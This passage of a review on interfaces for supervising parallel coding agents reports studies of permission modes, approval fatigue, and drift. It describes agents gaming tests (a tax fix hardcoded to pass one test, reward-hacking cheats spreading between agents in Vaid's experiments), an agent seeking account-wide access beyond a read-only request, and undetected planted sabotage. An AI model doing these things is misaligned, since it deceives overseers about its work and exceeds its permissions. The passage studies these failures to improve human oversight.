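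The first four differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. Developers reported becoming much better at noticing that an agent needed them, but hardly better at fixing the problem. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary setup.

The test may understate the gain in speed. With ParallelPilot, 14 of the 16 developers finished all six tickets and had nothing left to do. Six of the eight who used it first also applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it. But the tool combined a planning model, a log and a dashboard, so the test can't show which of these helped.

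A bigger problem is that nobody had to review the code. The researchers checked that each finished ticket corresponded to a real change, but not how well the change worked. Throughput rose by 63%, from one ticket every 3.7 minutes to one every 2.2. If each ticket also needed five minutes of review after the coding, it would take 8.7 minutes without the tool and 7.2 with it, and throughput would rise by only about 20%. If developers reviewed one ticket while agents worked on the next, they would finish one every five minutes with or without the tool.

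### AgentGUI: reading what an agent did

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for observing and steering agents that run for hours, a purpose closer to review. The interface shows a pixel-art office in which each agent has a desk. To start a job, the user picks an empty desk and types a request. Opening a desk shows a timeline, a feed of the agent's reasoning and actions, its files and its terminal output. The user can interrupt the agent, rewrite its task or hand the desk to a stronger model.

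In the user study, eight people each read the records of two finished jobs, one in AgentGUI and one in the standard dashboard for the same kind of agent. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each job, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. With AgentGUI, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%, although one low score with the standard dashboard accounts for some of the difference in accuracy.

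This is evidence that people find information faster when the record is clearer. However, the participants were given the questions, while a developer reviewing an agent's work has to think of them, such as whether the agent changed anything it shouldn't have. The study also used finished jobs, so nobody had to catch a mistake as it happened.

AgentGUI also has an automated manager meant to catch drift, which is an agent's gradual departure from what its supervisor asked for. The manager turns the task into a list of criteria, compares them with the agent's record and files, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested it on small models that had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient's medical records. They ran each of four models 50 times:

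| Size of the working model | Completed before the audit | Completed after one audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion parameters | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so an agent that produced all 15 files with the wrong patient's data would have got full marks. The 4-billion-parameter model gained the most, apparently because it had tried to save files where it lacked permission, and the manager's comments led it to correct this. The correction was helpful, but the agent hadn't drifted from its instructions. The before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the manager's advice from that of a second try.

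### What an agent may do without asking

Catching drift early depends partly on when an agent has to stop and ask. Coding tools call their autonomy settings permission modes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Developers who tired of this could limit the agent to a sandbox, an isolated space where it could do little damage, or switch off the prompts.

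Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a new default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August. The main choices are now:

| Setting | Who checks an action |
| --- | --- |
| Manual approval | The developer, except for kinds of action they have allowed in advance |
| Auto mode | A separate AI classifier |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody |

The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secret data to an outside site. To take one of these actions, a developer has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

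Permission given in advance is a standing order, and it can cover more than the person who wrote it realises. For example, a rule that allows any Python command permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Auto mode ignores rules this broad.

Other tools offer similar choices. OpenAI's Codex has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode, and Cursor has an auto-run setting in which the agent approves its own actions. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, a review of 22 agent systems, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) treat user-written rules as a way to override such settings. They also point out that the designer of a stop button has to decide whether an interrupted agent halts at once, finishes its current step or undoes what it has just done. A *StarCraft* soldier can retreat at any moment without leaving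 anything half finished, but an agent that stops halfway through renaming a function may leave the program unable to run.

### How often people approve, interrupt or look away

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. A high approval rate can be reasonable, since most commands are routine and a plan contains more to disagree with. But an experiment suggests that people often don't read the prompts.

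Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught six commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

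The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a real database to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Even so, the drop from 17% to 5% is a reason for caution when designing interfaces that move people between approvals faster.

Experienced users let agents run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between stops) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

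Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The numbers fit that explanation, though experienced users may also set harder tasks that go wrong more often. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

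These figures come from before auto mode became the default. By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts already off.

Users also tend to decide what to do and leave the agent to decide how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. One message typically led to about ten actions. The percentages are approximate because Claude classified the decisions, but they suggest that much of what users see when they review an agent's work is new to them.

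Permission checks catch one kind of drift, where an agent does something dangerous that nobody asked for. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records and Claude tried to get a role with full control of the account. Auto mode stopped it because the action didn't match the request. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for. People chose their own modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. But an agent that spends an hour improving the wrong page may never do anything a permission check would block.

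### Five agents on one map

Suppose a developer runs an online bookshop and has five agents at work. A map like AgentCraft's might show the following:

| Job | What the map shows | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add gift wrapping | Finished | The new option works |
| Update delivery prices | Needs an answer | The agent lacks a password for the courier's website |
| Clear out old orders | Needs approval | The agent wants to delete 3,000 records |
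| Make search faster | Busy in the search files | The agent is redesigning the results page instead |
| Fix a sales tax error | Finished | The agent made the failing test pass without fixing the error |

The map almost completely solves the delivery problem. The developer sees that the agent is stuck, jumps to it and supplies the password. Without the map, the agent might wait an hour.

When the agent requests approval to delete old orders, the map shows only that it needs approval. The developer has to read the request, and perhaps look at a few of the records, to decide whether to approve it. If some of those orders are still waiting for refunds, approving the request without checking is worse than leaving the agent idle.

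The search agent looks as busy as it would if it were doing the right work. Its position would show if it had strayed into the payment files, but it is working on the results page, which belongs to search, so its position looks right even though its work is wrong. ParallelPilot wouldn't raise an alert either, because its cues are questions, errors, long silences and reports of completion. AgentGUI's manager could compare the work with the original request, but its automatic audits run only when a desk is idle. The developer has to open the list of changes and notice that none of them makes searching faster.

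The reports on the gift wrapping and the sales tax look identical. But the tax agent found a test that expected £2.40 for one basket of books, and wrote code that returns £2.40 for that basket. Every other customer still pays the wrong tax. The developer can discover this by reading the code or trying a different basket. They can't tell in advance which report is false, so they need to check both.

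If the developer needs one minute to answer the first agent, three to judge the deletion and ten to check each of the other three jobs, the work takes 34 minutes. A map that made switching between agents instant would barely reduce that. It would mainly help the developer deal with the stuck agents first, so that those agents could work while the developer reviews the other jobs.

The reviews would take even longer if the developer read every line. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person needs 3.5 to 10 minutes to read what an agent writes in one minute. The developer could also miss problems despite reading carefully. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to spot sabotage that an agent had planted in its code.

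### When one agent's cheat becomes another's example

So far, each agent in the bookshop has gone wrong by itself, but agents that share a project can read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how this affects cheating.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. Agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could fail the faulty test or report it. Agents that cheated wrote code to produce the wrong answer, much like the agent working on sales tax.

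In teams, agents could open a record of the others' submissions. A program marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. These results come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| No team-mates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
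| An accepted cheat that an audit had then reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw those cheats copied them. One reason may be that agents could learn from the record how to cheat, as well as take it as a sign that cheating was allowed. The test was faulty and every correct program failed it, so the cheat gave them a working example of how to pass.

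Warnings helped most when they came early. When one team-mate had cheated and nobody had marked the result, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. An honest team-mate's warning in the group chat reduced that to 12, and a second warning to two. But once a cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating didn't always continue, since every agent in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

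Every task in these experiments contained a test that no program could pass without cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary work. The close correlation between the agents' failures matters more to a supervisor than the rates themselves.

Suppose the bookshop's developer discovers the false tax fix. If each of the other four agents independently had a 7% chance of cheating, the developer should expect 0.28 more cheats. The expected number rises to about 3.8 if all four saw the accepted fix, then faced similar faulty tests and copied it 94% of the time. A developer who finds one cheat therefore has reason to check every agent that could have read it.

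It also makes agreement between agents less reassuring. Salomon proposes producing ten versions of a program, but this gives ten independent chances of finding a good one only if the agents work separately. If they can see each other's accepted work, all ten versions may contain the same trick. AgentCraft lets people and agents share a workspace and a chat, which could spread a bad example or a warning that stops others from copying it.

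Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. A supervisor could also keep work out of the shared record until someone has reviewed it, so that other agents can't see a cheat and copy it before it is caught. Vaid didn't test whether removing a rejected cheat stops other agents from copying it.

### Is the map more than decoration?

One argument for game-style interfaces is that they can direct the user's attention to agents that need help. ParallelPilot's results suggest that showing this clearly makes a large difference. A map can also show relationships that a list doesn't, such as two agents about to edit the same file. People who grew up with strategy games may need little training to read such a map.

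A game-style display may also be more pleasant to watch. In *Watching a game simulation*, Belshaw describes using an old iPad to display Age of Agents, a similar tool in which agents hurry to mines, markets and libraries. Belshaw found it calmer than fast-scrolling text and could still see when an agent needed attention. One person's enjoyment isn't evidence of better work, but someone who likes a display may look at it more often.

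The argument against game-style interfaces is that none of the measured benefits required a game. ParallelPilot used ordinary cards and columns. AgentGUI has a pixel-art office, but participants in its study spent their time looking up facts in records, and a plainer interface with the same timeline might have worked just as well for them. None of the experiments covered here compared a map with a plain list of the same information.

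Some habits from strategy games could make review worse. A good player keeps every unit busy and responds to alerts as fast as possible. A developer who manages agents this way will produce more work to check and approve requests quickly. People already approve nearly all of these requests. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more sets of changes, which is a gain only if somebody can review them properly.

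Long and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem without a game interface. One developer noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" and asked the agents fewer follow-up questions. Others said checking each session by hand had been a nuisance but kept them familiar with the code. Once the tool did the tracking, they knew less about it when they had to step in.

A map helps developers notice stuck agents and overlapping work, but it adds little for the search and tax agents. Designers could make it more useful there by changing what it counts as finished. The tax agent's unit could stay marked "unchecked" until its code passed a hidden test and the developer confirmed the result. Selecting a unit could also show the original order beside the changes, making the search agent's detour easier to spot.

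A fair test would give developers the same agents and information, shown once as a map and once as a list, and plant several errors in the agents' work. It should measure how many jobs the developers finish and how many of the planted errors end up in the accepted code.
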